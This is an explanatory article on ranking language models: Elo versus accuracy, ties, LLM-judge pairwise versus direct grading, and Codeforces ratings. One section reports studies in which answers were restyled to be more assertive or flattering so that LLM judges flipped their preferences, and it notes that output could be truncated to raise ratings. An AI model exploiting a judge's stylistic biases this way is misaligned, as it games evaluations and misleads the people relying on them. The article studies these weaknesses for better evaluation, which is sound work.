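F1 is calculated over a whole test set, so an evaluator who compares models post by post has to reward something else. With yes-or-no answers, that is accuracy.

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 posts are toxic, and the program that never flags anything has an F1 of 0. A classifier that finds 80 of the toxic posts and raises 130 false alarms has an F1 of 160 / 310, or 0.52, so it wins a match decided by F1, as in TextClass Benchmark. If each post is a separate match, the classifier wins on the 80 toxic posts it caught, the program wins on the 130 harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flagged, and they tie on the other 790. Without the ties, the program leads by 400 × log₁₀(130 / 80), or about 84 Elo points. If ties count as half-wins, its expected score is 0.525 and its lead is about 17 points.

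The Elo order follows accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), not F1. Something similar happened on Jigsaw. XLM-RoBERTa Bayesian has an F1 of 0.171 and an AUC of 0.501, so its scores separate toxic from harmless comments no better than chance. After rounding, it still ranks above DistilBERT (F1 0.523) because its accuracy is higher.

The result also depends on how common toxic posts are. If the classifier's error rates stay the same, the program that never flags wins whenever fewer than about 15% of posts are toxic. In a test set of 500 toxic and 500 harmless posts, the classifier would win 400 comparisons and lose about 72, a lead of nearly 300 Elo points if ties are excluded. When one class is rare, balancing the classes is one way to make item-level wins useful. The Elo order then follows balanced accuracy, though it still doesn't follow F1.

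### What evaluators do with ties

The difference in that example is 84 points if ties are left out and 17 points if they are counted. Both figures are correct, but the first covers only the posts on which exactly one of the two is right, while the second covers all the posts. Readers can't tell which kind of figure they are looking at unless the evaluator publishes the tie rule with the rating. Evalica, the software library that Ustalov wrote and the study used, counts a tie as half a win by default.

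Counting ties as half-wins brings the scores closer together. On the rounded Jigsaw outputs, XGBoost gets more than twice as many comments wrong as TTA + PL (24.6% against 10.5%), but their scores differ by only 55 points. When there are many ties, the evaluator also needs more comparisons to get a stable order. To test how much ties matter when the scores are far apart, Levtsov and Ustalov replaced a growing share of the CEval results with artificial ties. When half of the results were ties, the Bradley–Terry ranking still had a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking by average chrF.

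Dropping ties looks harmless, because between two models it never changes who is ahead. With three or more models it can. Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions:

- C gets 50 right.
- B gets the same 50 right, and 10 more.
- A gets 61 right, but a different mix. It beats C on 36 questions and loses on 25. It beats B on 31 and loses on 30.

A has the most correct answers and also beat B head to head. But a Bradley–Terry model fit only to the decisive results puts B about 31 points above A, because B beat C 10–0. When the 90 ties between B and C count as half-wins, B's expected score against C falls to 55%, and A leads B by about 3.5 points.

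*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy and a fit to decisive wins can rank models differently even with unlimited questions, because the fit depends on how the models' correct answers overlap and accuracy does not. In practice, the researchers found that this rarely matters much. They had 20 reasoning models answer four sets of 30 competition maths problems, 80 times per problem, and ranked the models with 72 methods, including Bradley–Terry, Elo and several voting rules. Agreement with the accuracy ranking, measured by another rank correlation, Kendall's tau, averaged 0.93 to 0.95 on the four sets. Depending on the set, 19 to 34 methods matched the accuracy order exactly.

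A third option is to model ties explicitly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) covers two extensions of Bradley–Terry, one by Rao and Kupper and one by Davidson, that give a tie its own probability, which rises as the two models' strengths get closer. Both extensions treat a tie as evidence that the models are probably similar, and they can predict how often users will see no difference.

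### Rare, large errors

When outputs have degrees of quality, wins and averages can also disagree because a big win counts no more than a narrow one, as in TextClass Benchmark. Suppose one text generator has an error of 0.10 on nine texts and 1.00 on a tenth, and another has an error of 0.12 on all ten. The first has a higher average error, 0.19, but it wins nine of the ten comparisons, which is a lead of about 382 Elo points.

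The erratic generator has the lower average only if it fails on fewer than about 2.2% of texts, but it wins most comparisons if it fails on fewer than half. Between those failure rates, the two rankings contradict each other.

Levtsov and Ustalov added deliberately damaged versions of the six CEval systems to the pool. They made these by appending long random strings to a random 5% of the outputs. The average edit distance of Crowd, the best system, rose from 162 to 273, or over 2,000 extra edits per damaged text. Five of the six damaged systems had a worse edit distance than every undamaged one, but the Elo ratings fell by only 8 to 42 points. The damaged version of MICE was eighth of the twelve by edit distance but sixth by Bradley–Terry, ahead of three undamaged systems.

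The type of absolute metric matters as much as the choice between wins and averages. chrF is also an average, but Crowd's chrF only fell from 81.3 to 80.0. A text's chrF can't go below zero, so ruining 5% of the texts can lower a system's score by only about 5%. Edit distance has no upper limit, so a single text with a long enough string attached can dominate the average.

Levtsov and Ustalov also measured how well each ranking put undamaged systems above damaged ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Bradley–Terry scored between 0.66 and 0.70. They report 0.37 for edit distance, which matches a ranking with the largest distance first. The correct order puts the smallest distance first, and their results then give about 0.87, so edit distance detected the damage better than Bradley–Terry did.

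They still consider the stability of the pairwise ranking a strength, because averages can underrate a good model that makes rare but serious errors. *Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) argues this most fully. It shows that averaging ranks two systems by the mean of their item-by-item differences, while Bradley–Terry ranks them by the median. In the example above, the median difference favours the erratic generator by 0.02 and the mean difference favours the steady one by 0.07. Peyrard and colleagues also re-ranked the systems in 296 real evaluations of translation, summarization, image captioning and dialogue. Averages and Bradley–Terry ordered 9% of the pairs differently and disagreed about the best system in 40% of the evaluations.

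That is far more disagreement than Hariri and colleagues found. The difference makes sense because an answer scored only as right or wrong can't be wrong by a large amount.

Peyrard and colleagues argue that anyone who prefers the average in such a case has to believe that the better system does worse on most of the test. To the objection that a few hard items might matter more than many easy ones, they reply that the test should then contain more hard items. This works if the evaluator knows which items are hard, but it doesn't help when failures occur at random, as in the CEval experiment, because no change to the mix of texts would make a 5% failure rate count for more.

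The forecasting benchmark *fev-bench* reports both a win rate and a skill score, which measures how much a model improves on a simple baseline that repeats the last season. AutoETS, a standard statistical method, has an average win rate of 33.0% against the other models, compared with 19.6% for the baseline. But AutoETS has a skill score of −26.8% for probabilistic forecasts, worse than the baseline's zero. A shop that chose AutoETS for its higher win rate could have larger forecasting errors overall than if it had copied last year's sales.

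### When to count wins and when to average

Counting wins is the right choice when the direction of a difference is meaningful but its size isn't, as when people compare two essays and no metric exists for how much better one is. It is also reasonable for a metric like edit distance, which grows with the length of the text, if the evaluator has reason to think the extreme values are artefacts. For example, a translation system's output may include a stray string that a later program will remove, and that string shouldn't determine whether a company buys the system.

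Averaging is right when the total error matters, as with money lost on unsold stock, or when a rare failure does serious harm. If one customer in twenty would receive 2,000 characters of nonsense, the average reflects this but the win count barely does. A separate failure rate would show it even more clearly.

When models answer the same test items and each answer is either right or wrong, accuracy ranks them in the same order as an Elo score that counts ties as half-wins. Accuracy also shows how often each model is right, so converting it to Elo is useful only if the evaluator wants to combine it with other pairwise results. When one class is rare, precision, recall and F1 measure how well a model identifies that class, which item-level wins don't measure separately.

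Levtsov and Ustalov similarly recommend absolute metrics where quality is easy to define and pairwise comparison where it isn't. They advise comparing classifiers' confidence scores item by item only if those scores have similar ranges.

An evaluator who has the item-level outputs can compute both rankings with almost no extra work. If they disagree, a histogram of the item-by-item differences usually shows why. Peyrard and colleagues include this plot in their free software. A long tail on one side means rare, large errors. A tall, narrow peak just beside zero means one model wins by margins too small for anyone to notice, as when XGBoost output 1 and its rivals output 0.97.

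## Question-answering benchmarks: preference rankings checked against accuracy

Levtsov and Ustalov needed labels to decide who won each item. Evaluators who publish Elo scores for language models often have no labels, so they ask a person or an LLM judge which of two answers is better. A common worry is that judges reward answers that look good, whether or not they are right. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tested this on five benchmarks with known answers. Remeli and Hardt ranked the models by the choices of an LLM judge that could not see the correct answers, then checked the ranking against accuracy.

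### Ranking models without the answer key

Some of the benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. Remeli and Hardt removed the options, because an answer that is only the letter C has no style for a judge to respond to. They also left out questions that make no sense without options, such as "Which is the odd one out?"

For each comparison, the judge saw a question and two models' answers and had to pick the answer it was more confident was correct, with no ties allowed. Remeli and Hardt fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices. The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The table's last column counts the pairs of models that its choices ranked in the opposite order to accuracy. A random ranking would put about half of all pairs in the wrong order.

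| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Models | Comparisons | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | hard questions from many fields | 492 | 12 | 30,000 | 4 of 66 (6%) |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level problems | 126 | 10 | 5,000 | 4 of 45 (8.9%) |
| GSM8K | grade-school maths | 1,318 | 27 | 100,000 | 26 of 351 (7.4%) |
| BBH | 17 reasoning tasks | 4,583 | 13 | 115,000 | 6 of 78 (7.7%) |
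| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 500 | 11 | 10,000 | 11 of 55 (20%) |

On the first four benchmarks, Spearman's rho between the preference and accuracy rankings was above 0.9. On GSM8K and BBH the judge made only 20–30% of the possible comparisons, and the agreement was as good as on the benchmarks where it made them all. SimpleQA was much harder for the judge, which answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly.

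Agreement with accuracy also depended on the rating method. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Kendall's tau was 0.79 for the Bradley–Terry fit and 0.72 for match-by-match Elo.

Remeli and Hardt made the task somewhat easier by filtering the models. They dropped any model that often gave answers they couldn't parse or that scored below a minimum accuracy. If two models were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, they dropped one of them, because a ranking is most likely to get close pairs wrong. When they put the close models back on GSM8K, the number of models rose from 27 to 41 and tau fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. They didn't repeat this check on the other benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, one percentage point is about one question, so the accuracy ranking itself must be partly luck.

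### Why a judge can rank answers that it can't mark

An evaluator could also show the judge one answer at a time and ask whether it is correct, which Remeli and Hardt call direct judging. This takes one call to the judge per answer, while their pairwise comparisons took about two to five times as many calls.

With a good judge, marking answers directly is at least as accurate as comparing them. OpenAI's o3 had a mean tau of 0.85 when it marked answers directly and 0.82 when it compared them. Even gpt-oss-20b did slightly better with direct marking on four of the five benchmarks. But on SimpleQA its marks put 38.2% of the model pairs in the wrong order, almost twice as many as its comparisons did. The table gives Kendall's tau between each of the five judges' rankings and the accuracy ranking on SimpleQA.

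| Judge | Judge's own accuracy on SimpleQA | Tau, comparing answers | Tau, marking answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| gemma-3-27b | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 |

Comparing answers beat marking them for three of the four weak judges, but it didn't always produce a useful ranking. A tau of 0.16 means 42% of the model pairs were in the wrong order. The better evidence for comparing comes from phi-4, a small Microsoft model, on the other benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, its comparisons gave a tau of 0.91 and its marks gave −0.09.

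A simple model explains how a poor judge can produce a good ranking. Suppose models A and B have accuracies a and b. When exactly one of their answers is right, the judge picks it with probability j. When both are right or both are wrong, it picks at random. The chance that A wins a comparison is then

½ + (j − ½) × (a − b).

If A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, a perfect judge prefers A in 60% of comparisons. A judge who picks the correct answer 80% of the time when only one model is right prefers A in 56%, and one who does so 60% of the time prefers A in 52%. Any judge better than a coin flip will put A ahead, given enough comparisons. But the same two models are 70, 42 or 14 Elo points apart, depending on the judge, so you can't work out either model's accuracy, or even the difference between them, from the gap.

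Direct marking would also rank the models correctly if the judge made the same kinds of errors on every model. Collot and colleagues showed that the measured difference between two models would then be the true difference times a constant. In practice, the errors differ from model to model, partly because a judge tends to accept answers it would have given itself.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using a leaderboard of 71 models that all answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, marking the others against its answers. This scored models weaker than the judge too high, especially if they came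 from the same company, and stronger models too low. An exact copy of the judge would score 100%, and a perfect model would score only as high as the judge's accuracy.

A judge that marks single answers also has to decide how good an answer must be to pass, which it doesn't need to do when comparing two answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, a 2025 paper, tested 12 judge models and found that they rated single answers generously because most answers seem strong in isolation. A judge that passes nearly every answer gives nearly every model the same mark.

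Gemma-3-27b is an exception. It marked 91.3% of the attempted SimpleQA answers as correct, which is far too high to be an accurate measure. The three weakest models were wrong on about 90% of the questions they attempted, but Gemma marked only 7.6–21.6% of their answers as incorrect. It marked even fewer of the three strongest models' answers as incorrect (1.2–2.2%), so its ranking was still good.

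Phi-4 failed for a different reason. SimpleQA lets a model decline to answer and measures accuracy only on the questions it attempts, but Phi-4 marked 77% of the non-answers as incorrect, which penalized the models that declined most often. In the pairwise test, Remeli and Hardt removed every pair that contained a non-answer, because some Claude models declined up to 62% of the questions. The two tests on SimpleQA therefore differed slightly, which may explain some of the advantage of pairwise comparison.

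### When both answers are right or both are wrong

In about 58% of the comparisons, the two answers were either both right or both wrong. The simple model treats these as coin flips, but the judge still tended to prefer the more accurate model's answer. When Remeli and Hardt fitted the ratings to these pairs alone, tau fell only from 0.80 to 0.68.

They traced part of this to what they call echo, where a model gives its final answer and then fails to stop. It may repeat the last sentence many times or make up new questions and answer them. Using an LLM as a detector, they found echo in 65% of the answers on BBH, ranging from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Less accurate models echo more, so a judge that prefers answers without echo will tend to favour accurate models even when both answers are right or both are wrong.

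To test whether echo caused the preference, Remeli and Hardt took 500 pairs of BBH answers that had no echo and were either both right or both wrong. They added echo to one answer in each pair by appending the question and answer three more times, then asked o3 to choose again.

| Version | o3 prefers answer A |
|---|---|
| No echo | 65% |
| Echo added to A | 29% |
| Echo added to B | 81% |

The researchers also ran the experiment on 108 pairs in which only one answer was right. The difference between adding echo to A and adding it to B shrank from 52 percentage points to 7, a gap that could be due to chance. They conclude that the judge relies on correctness when it can, but with so few pairs, the true difference could be as large as 21 points.

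This makes the good agreement with accuracy somewhat fragile. A developer could cut off a model's output after the final answer, which would raise its rating without making it more accurate. Echo also can't distinguish between models that always stop on time, so the 58% of pairs would probably be less informative in a pool of strong recent models.

Remeli and Hardt also corrected the ratings for two known biases of LLM judges, a preference for certain styles and a preference for answers from the judge's own model family. They measured style by an answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases, as earlier work on Arena's human votes had done. They added a term for each feature to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the fit could attribute some wins to style or family instead of strength. The corrections slightly improved agreement with accuracy on some benchmarks, mainly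 MMLU-Pro, and otherwise changed little.

### Studies that change the style on purpose

The style corrections made little difference for models that nobody had tuned to score well with the judge. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate changes in style. For pairs of answers to general chat questions, a model rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content, and the judge evaluated the pair again. On average over four open-weight judges, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers and in 9% when it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

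They also built pairs in which both answers followed all the formatting instructions, so a judge asked only about formatting should have called a tie. When the judges scored the answers separately, they gave identical scores in 85–93% of cases. When they compared the answers, they called a tie in only 2–7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

When one answer broke one or two of its three formatting instructions, rewriting it in an assertive tone made pairwise judges much less likely to choose the better answer. Judges who scored each answer separately stayed about as accurate as before. Tripathi and colleagues also rewrote the answers of the three lowest-rated models in a pool of six. Those models climbed sharply in an Elo ranking based on pairwise comparisons and moved less in one computed from the separate scores.

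This seems to conflict with the echo experiment, in which o3 mostly ignored the echo when one answer was right. The experiments used different judges, and an echo may be easier to ignore than confidence because it looks like a malfunction rather than a sign of competence. Remeli and Hardt say they didn't test models optimized to win comparisons. Their result supports using comparisons to rank models whose developers aren't trying to exploit the judge, a condition that is hard to guarantee on a public leaderboard.

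When there is no answer key, several studies favour comparing answers over scoring them. The largest difference is in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and 51 lawyers either compared the answers or scored them with a detailed rubric written by experts. Comparisons recovered the intended order with a mean Spearman's rho of 0.908, against 0.150 for the rubrics, and took less than half the time.

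The difference is much smaller for single judgements. Comparisons favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%, counting ties as half. As in the formula above, a modest edge produces a reliable ranking when an evaluator pools enough judgements.

But better answers in this study were usually longer. When Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to reverse the length difference, they estimated that about 66% of the comparisons' edge over chance was associated with length. If that applies to the whole 16.9-point edge, only about 6 points remain, close to the rubrics' 4.2. Favoring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias here, since a thorough legal analysis often has to be long.

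Other recent results show a smaller gap between comparisons and direct scores. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) found that a scale built from five judges' comparisons matched the order of human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores did. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) found that two judges agreed more when they compared pieces of advice than when they scored them separately, but that separate scores were the more reliable way to judge quality.

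Comparing answers seems safer when the judge may be weak or when people find it hard to write down what makes an answer good. Marking each answer on its own is cheaper and harder to manipulate, and it works well if the judge knows the subject.

### DiagnosticIQ: wins decided by the answer key

An evaluator who has the answer key can compute Elo scores without a judge. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this for 29 models, using 6,690 multiple-choice questions about maintaining industrial equipment. A typical question describes the sensor readings that triggered an alarm and asks which fault or repair best fits them. A model beat another on a question if it was right and the other was wrong. They dropped the ties and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining 633,252 results.

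The Elo scores had a correlation of 0.993 with accuracy, and the two rankings had a Spearman's rho of 0.997. De Silva and colleagues describe the accuracy as macro accuracy, the average over 16 types of equipment, but the figures they list beside the Elo scores match plain accuracy on the 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant action.

We should expect such close agreement, because the same right and wrong answers determine both scores. Elo hardly adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, although De Silva and colleagues recommend reporting it as well because they believe it does. If r of a model's 28 rivals answer a question correctly, the model gains 28 − r wins for a right answer and takes r losses for a wrong one. Answering correctly instead of incorrectly therefore raises the model's wins minus losses by 28, however hard the question is.

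The Bradley–Terry ranking can still differ slightly from the accuracy ranking because the fit leaves out ties. For example, it puts Claude Sonnet 4 one Elo point above a version of o1 that is 0.2 percentage points more accurate. De Silva and colleagues report a larger difference for Llama 3.1 405B, which they rank 24th by Elo and 18th by macro accuracy, but their full table puts it 22nd by macro accuracy, a gap of only two places.

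The large number of comparisons also made the ranking look more precise than it was. Claude Opus 4.6 led with an Elo of 1727, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1698 and GPT-5.4 at 1692. In an appendix, De Silva and colleagues call this a clean lead with confidence intervals that don't overlap, but the intervals for Claude (1711 to 1742) and Gemini (1684 to 1714) overlap slightly. Claude's 29-point lead over Gemini means winning about 54% of the questions that only one of the two models gets right.

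The main part of the paper, however, shows that the lead isn't reliable. All 5,180 questions were generated from 118 rules written by engineers, with about 44 variations on each rule. A model that gets one variation right usually gets the others right too, and the correlation between answers within a rule is 0.896. The standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (44 − 1) × 0.896, or about 40, which leaves the equivalent of about 130 independent questions.

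De Silva and colleagues compared the top two models rule by rule and found a p-value of 0.51, so a gap at least this large would appear about half the time if the models were equally good. None of the differences among the top four models was significant. The Elo confidence intervals were too narrow because the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, resampled questions instead of rules. Converting the answers into 633,252 wins and losses added no information, since each answer was reused in 28 comparisons.

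### Collective incompetence

Remeli and Hardt point out that a Bradley–Terry ranking can't detect what they call collective incompetence, because one model still comes first even if every model in the pool is bad at the task. *SoK: Grading Open-Text Legal Answers*, a 2026 review, similarly notes that comparing exam scripts ranks them against one another but gives no grade that still holds when the group of candidates changes.

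DiagnosticIQ has 5,180 questions, including 144 that all 29 models got wrong and 178 that all of them got right. These questions produce only ties, so removing them would leave every Elo score the same. Adding 5,180 questions that every model gets wrong would also leave the Elo scores unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 would still have an Elo of 1727, but its accuracy would fall from 77.4% to 38.7%.

If an LLM judge must always choose a winner, adding questions that no model can answer would change the ratings for the wrong reasons. The judge would choose between two wrong answers based on repeated wording, tone or length. The results could widen or narrow the gaps between models without showing that all of them had failed.

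A partial answer key is enough to check for collective incompetence. Kim and colleagues recommend using some ground-truth data to calibrate the judge's error rate separately for each model. If experts mark 200 randomly chosen answers from the top-rated model, the standard error of its estimated accuracy is at most about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a model that is right 40% of the time from one that is right 90%.

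## Codeforces ratings: an Elo score from problems solved

The Elo scores in DiagnosticIQ compare 29 models only with one another. Evaluators can also compare a model with people, usually on Codeforces, a website that has run programming contests several times a week since 2010. Contestants write programs to solve a set of problems, the site runs each program on hidden tests, and every contestant gets a rating on the Elo scale. According to *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026), a rating of 1600 puts a user in the top 11% of active participants, and 2400 in the top 1%.

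A model's Codeforces rating is still relative, but it is measured against a large group of people who already have ratings. Adding another model doesn't change those people's ratings, so they serve as an anchor, as human professionals do in the Remote Labor Index.

### From a place in the standings to a rating

Evaluators usually have the model write programs for problems from past contests and score them under the contests' rules. Harder problems earn more points, while late solutions and wrong attempts reduce the score. Evaluators then rank the model's score among those of the people who took part and give the model the rating at which a contestant would be expected to finish in that place.

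Suppose the model's rating is r and human entrant i has the rating r_i. The Elo formula gives each person's chance of finishing ahead of the model, and adding up these chances gives the number of people expected to finish ahead. CodeElo, a 2025 benchmark by Quan and colleagues, sets the sum equal to the model's place, m:

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i) / 400)).

Raising r always makes the sum smaller, so a computer can find the right r by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. The evaluator then averages the ratings from several contests.

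Codeforces' own formula, given in Mike Mirzayanov's *Open Codeforces Rating System* (2015), adds one to the same sum to get the expected place, because a contestant with nobody ahead is in first place. After each contest, Codeforces also moves a member's rating only part of the way toward the rating implied by their result, while CodeElo assigns the implied rating directly.

Suppose four people rated 2000, 1800, 1600 and 1400 score 3200, 2950, 1400 and 450 points in a contest. The four problems are worth 500, 1000, 1500 and 2000 points, each wrong attempt loses 50 points, and time doesn't count. A model that solves the first three problems without a wrong attempt has 3000 points and comes second. CodeElo's formula gives it the rating at which the four people's chances of beating it add up to 2, which is 1700 (0.85 + 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.15). If the formula adds one to the sum, the chances have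 to add up to 1, and the rating is 1958 (0.56 + 0.29 + 0.11 + 0.04).

| What the model does | Points | Place | Rating, CodeElo formula | Rating, with the plus one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves problems 1, 2 and 4 | 3500 | 1st | 1958 | infinite |
| Solves problems 1, 2 and 3 | 3000 | 2nd | 1700 | 1958 |
| Solves 1, 2 and 3 after two wrong attempts | 2900 | 3rd | 1442 | 1700 |

The model solves 75% of the problems in every row, but its rating varies by more than 500 points. In a real contest with a large field, a one-place difference and the plus one both have very little effect on the rating in the middle of the standings, but they still matter near the top.

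Solving time is harder to account for because a model can work on all the problems at once, so its speed isn't comparable with a person's. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) gave the model, for each problem it solved, the median score of the people who solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts. According to the paper, using the model's real thinking time would have produced a higher rating.

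### What the share of problems solved leaves out

Some evaluators estimate a model's rating from the difficulty ratings of the problems it attempts, rather than from contest standings. A person rated 2000 has a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 2000, so evaluators can treat the problem as an opponent. A model that solves half of a set of problems rated 1200 gets a rating of 1200, and one that solves half of a set rated 2800 gets 2800. But if every model attempts the same problems, a maximum-likelihood fit to these difficulties depends only on how many problems a model solves, not on which ones.

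A pass rate reported without the difficulty of the problems can therefore mislead. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng et al., 2025) cites a pass rate of 92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. On the paper's own benchmark of contest problems, the same model solved 14.1% of the easy problems and none of the harder ones. Its rating was 617, lower than the ratings of about four in five human contestants.

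OpenAI's results for o3, a model from early 2025, show how an average can conceal large differences between easier and harder problems. With ten submissions per problem, o3 solved 73 of 102 problems (72%), including 62 of the 67 rated below 2700 but only 11 of the 35 rated 2700 or higher. Its overall rating was 2724. *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, a December 2024 post by a Codeforces user, had suggested that a model could reach such a rating by solving easier problems quickly, without solving any near 2700. But OpenAI's method removed most of the speed advantage, and o3 did solve some of the very hard problems.

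Ratings computed against people can also rank models differently from pass rates. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, DeepSeek V3 solved 12.7% of the easy problems and Gemma 3 27B solved 8.5%. Neither solved any of the harder ones, but Gemma is rated 601 and DeepSeek 557. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues compare each model with the human participants, and the easy group includes every problem rated up to 2000, so a model's rating may depend on which easy problems it solved.

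A single rating can also mislead because a model often has a different mix of skills from a person with the same rating. One version of o4-mini was rated 2116 overall but only about 1500 on interactive problems, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge. OpenAI sampled 1,162 programs from o3 for each problem. Only one was correct on a problem rated 2000, while 690 were correct on a problem rated 2900.

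### How far one model's rating can move

*When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a rating depends on choices that evaluators often don't report. The team collected 79 contests held between February and September 2025 and kept 37, with 260 problems in total, whose answers they could check themselves.

Codeforces doesn't release its hidden tests, so a language model wrote difficult inputs, and the official solutions were run on them to get the right outputs. Together with the 649 sample tests from the site, this made 13,691 tests. For problems with more than one right answer, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checking program. The paper acknowledges that these tests may miss some errors, which would make the ratings too high.

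They evaluated five models on eight contests, two from each of Codeforces' four divisions. Division 1 is the hardest.

**Submission order.** A model may write several programs for one problem, some right and some wrong. Submitting a right one first brings no penalty, while submitting all the wrong ones first brings the largest possible penalty. The largest rating change from submission order was 394 points, for Qwen3 235B in one contest. The average change was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, it was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine. Unlike match order in ordinary Elo, submission order changes the score itself.

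A model's rating can vary with the choice of contests. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1,122 points. Kimi K2 had 2388.5 in Division 1 and 1500.5 in Division 4.

In three runs of the same eight contests, MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1832, 1503 and 1483, a range of 349 points. Kimi K2's average varied by only 29 points.

The differences between divisions seem to come partly from limits at both ends of the scale. MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 both had ratings of exactly 1500.5 in Division 4, which would make sense if both finished first, because CodeElo's formula gives the winner of a weak field a low rating, however good the winner is.

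The ratings also seem to have a floor. MiniMax-M2's published mean and standard deviation for the two Division 1 contests imply ratings of 3010 and 1098. DeepSeek v3.1 also had 1098 in one of those contests, so this is probably the rating for solving no problems in that contest. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and the two ratings differed by 1,348 points.

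With only two contests per division, a single problem can change these averages a lot. With 40 contests, the averages would vary much less between runs, but the choice of division would still matter.

### The gaps that laboratories report

The table compares the largest of these shifts with differences that AI companies have reported between their own systems.

| Change | Points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, same programs in a different order, one contest | 394 |
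| DeepSeek v3.1, Division 2 instead of Division 4 | 1,122 |
| MiniMax-M2, same contests run again | 349 |
| OpenAI o1-preview (1258) to o1 (1673) | 415 |
| OpenAI o1-ioi (2214) to o3 (2724) | 510 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (1530) to DeepSeek-R1-0528 (1930) | 400 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (3348) to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (3471) | 123 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the companies. OpenAI rated all its systems on one set of contests, so the choice of contests can't explain the gap between o1 and o3. Chance differences between runs could explain part of the gap, but probably not a 510-point average over 12 contests.

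Comparisons between reports are much less reliable. DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2029 for DeepSeek-R1 and later reported 1530 for the same version. NVIDIA's copy of the later results labels the test "Codeforces-Div1", so DeepSeek may have changed the mix of contests. *LiveCodeBench Pro* gives a third rating, 1442. Comparing the updated model's 1930 with the original 2029 would suggest that the update made the model worse, but DeepSeek's later table shows a gain of 400 points.

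A system's rating also depends on how it chooses its submissions. OpenAI's o1-ioi, a version of o1 trained further for programming contests, was rated 1807. Discarding programs that failed the public sample tests raised the same model's rating to 2092, and a fuller selection method raised it to 2214. The total gain of 407 points is about as large as the gain from o1-preview to o1, which came from more training.

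### Recommended practice and what evaluators do now

Zheng, Dong and colleagues advise against comparing these ratings in isolation. They recommend that evaluators use a standard procedure with a fixed submission order and set of contests, identify and reduce other sources of bias, and run each model several times.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a Codeforces rating based on 14 Division 1 contests with 114 problems. The model writes 32 programs for each problem, and the evaluators calculate the expected rating over every ordered selection of ten. This removes the luck of the order and reduces variation between runs. But the benchmark is internal, with tests written by DeepSeek's own experts, so outsiders can't easily repeat it.

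The evaluation in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) covers 40 contests from Divisions 1 and 2, allows up to eight submissions per problem and subtracts the expected penalty. The paper also lists the model's estimated place and rating in every contest, so readers can see whether a few contests dominate the average. The two protocols still differ in their contests and number of attempts, so their ratings aren't directly comparable.

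More recent ratings have the same problem. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Solvita*, used CodeElo's method on 12 contests and rated GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro between 2700 and 2850. DeepSeek's own figure for V4 Pro is 3348, about 500 to 650 points higher. All three models rose above 3000 when used in a system of cooperating agents that write, test and repair programs.

Li and colleagues used Codeforces rounds 952 to 963. OpenAI's list dates round 942 to April 2024 and round 969 to August 2024, so these contests took place about two years before the study. The models may have seen the problems and their solutions during training, although Li and colleagues describe the contests as later than the training data.

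### Ratings near the top of the human scale

The best models are now close to the top of the scale, where a rating depends on very few people. Mirzayanov describes a 2015 Division 1 contest in which a contestant rated 3503 had an expected place of 1.7 and one rated 3029 had an expected place of 10.7, so 474 points covered nine places. In that field, the 123 points between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the newer model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) would correspond to about one place.

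The field of human contestants may also be changing. Codeforces has banned AI tools during contests since September 2024, but it can't check whether contestants comply and doesn't enforce the rule, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes. Someone who submits a model's programs will finish higher than their rating predicts. Any model that finishes behind them then gets a lower place and therefore a lower estimated rating.

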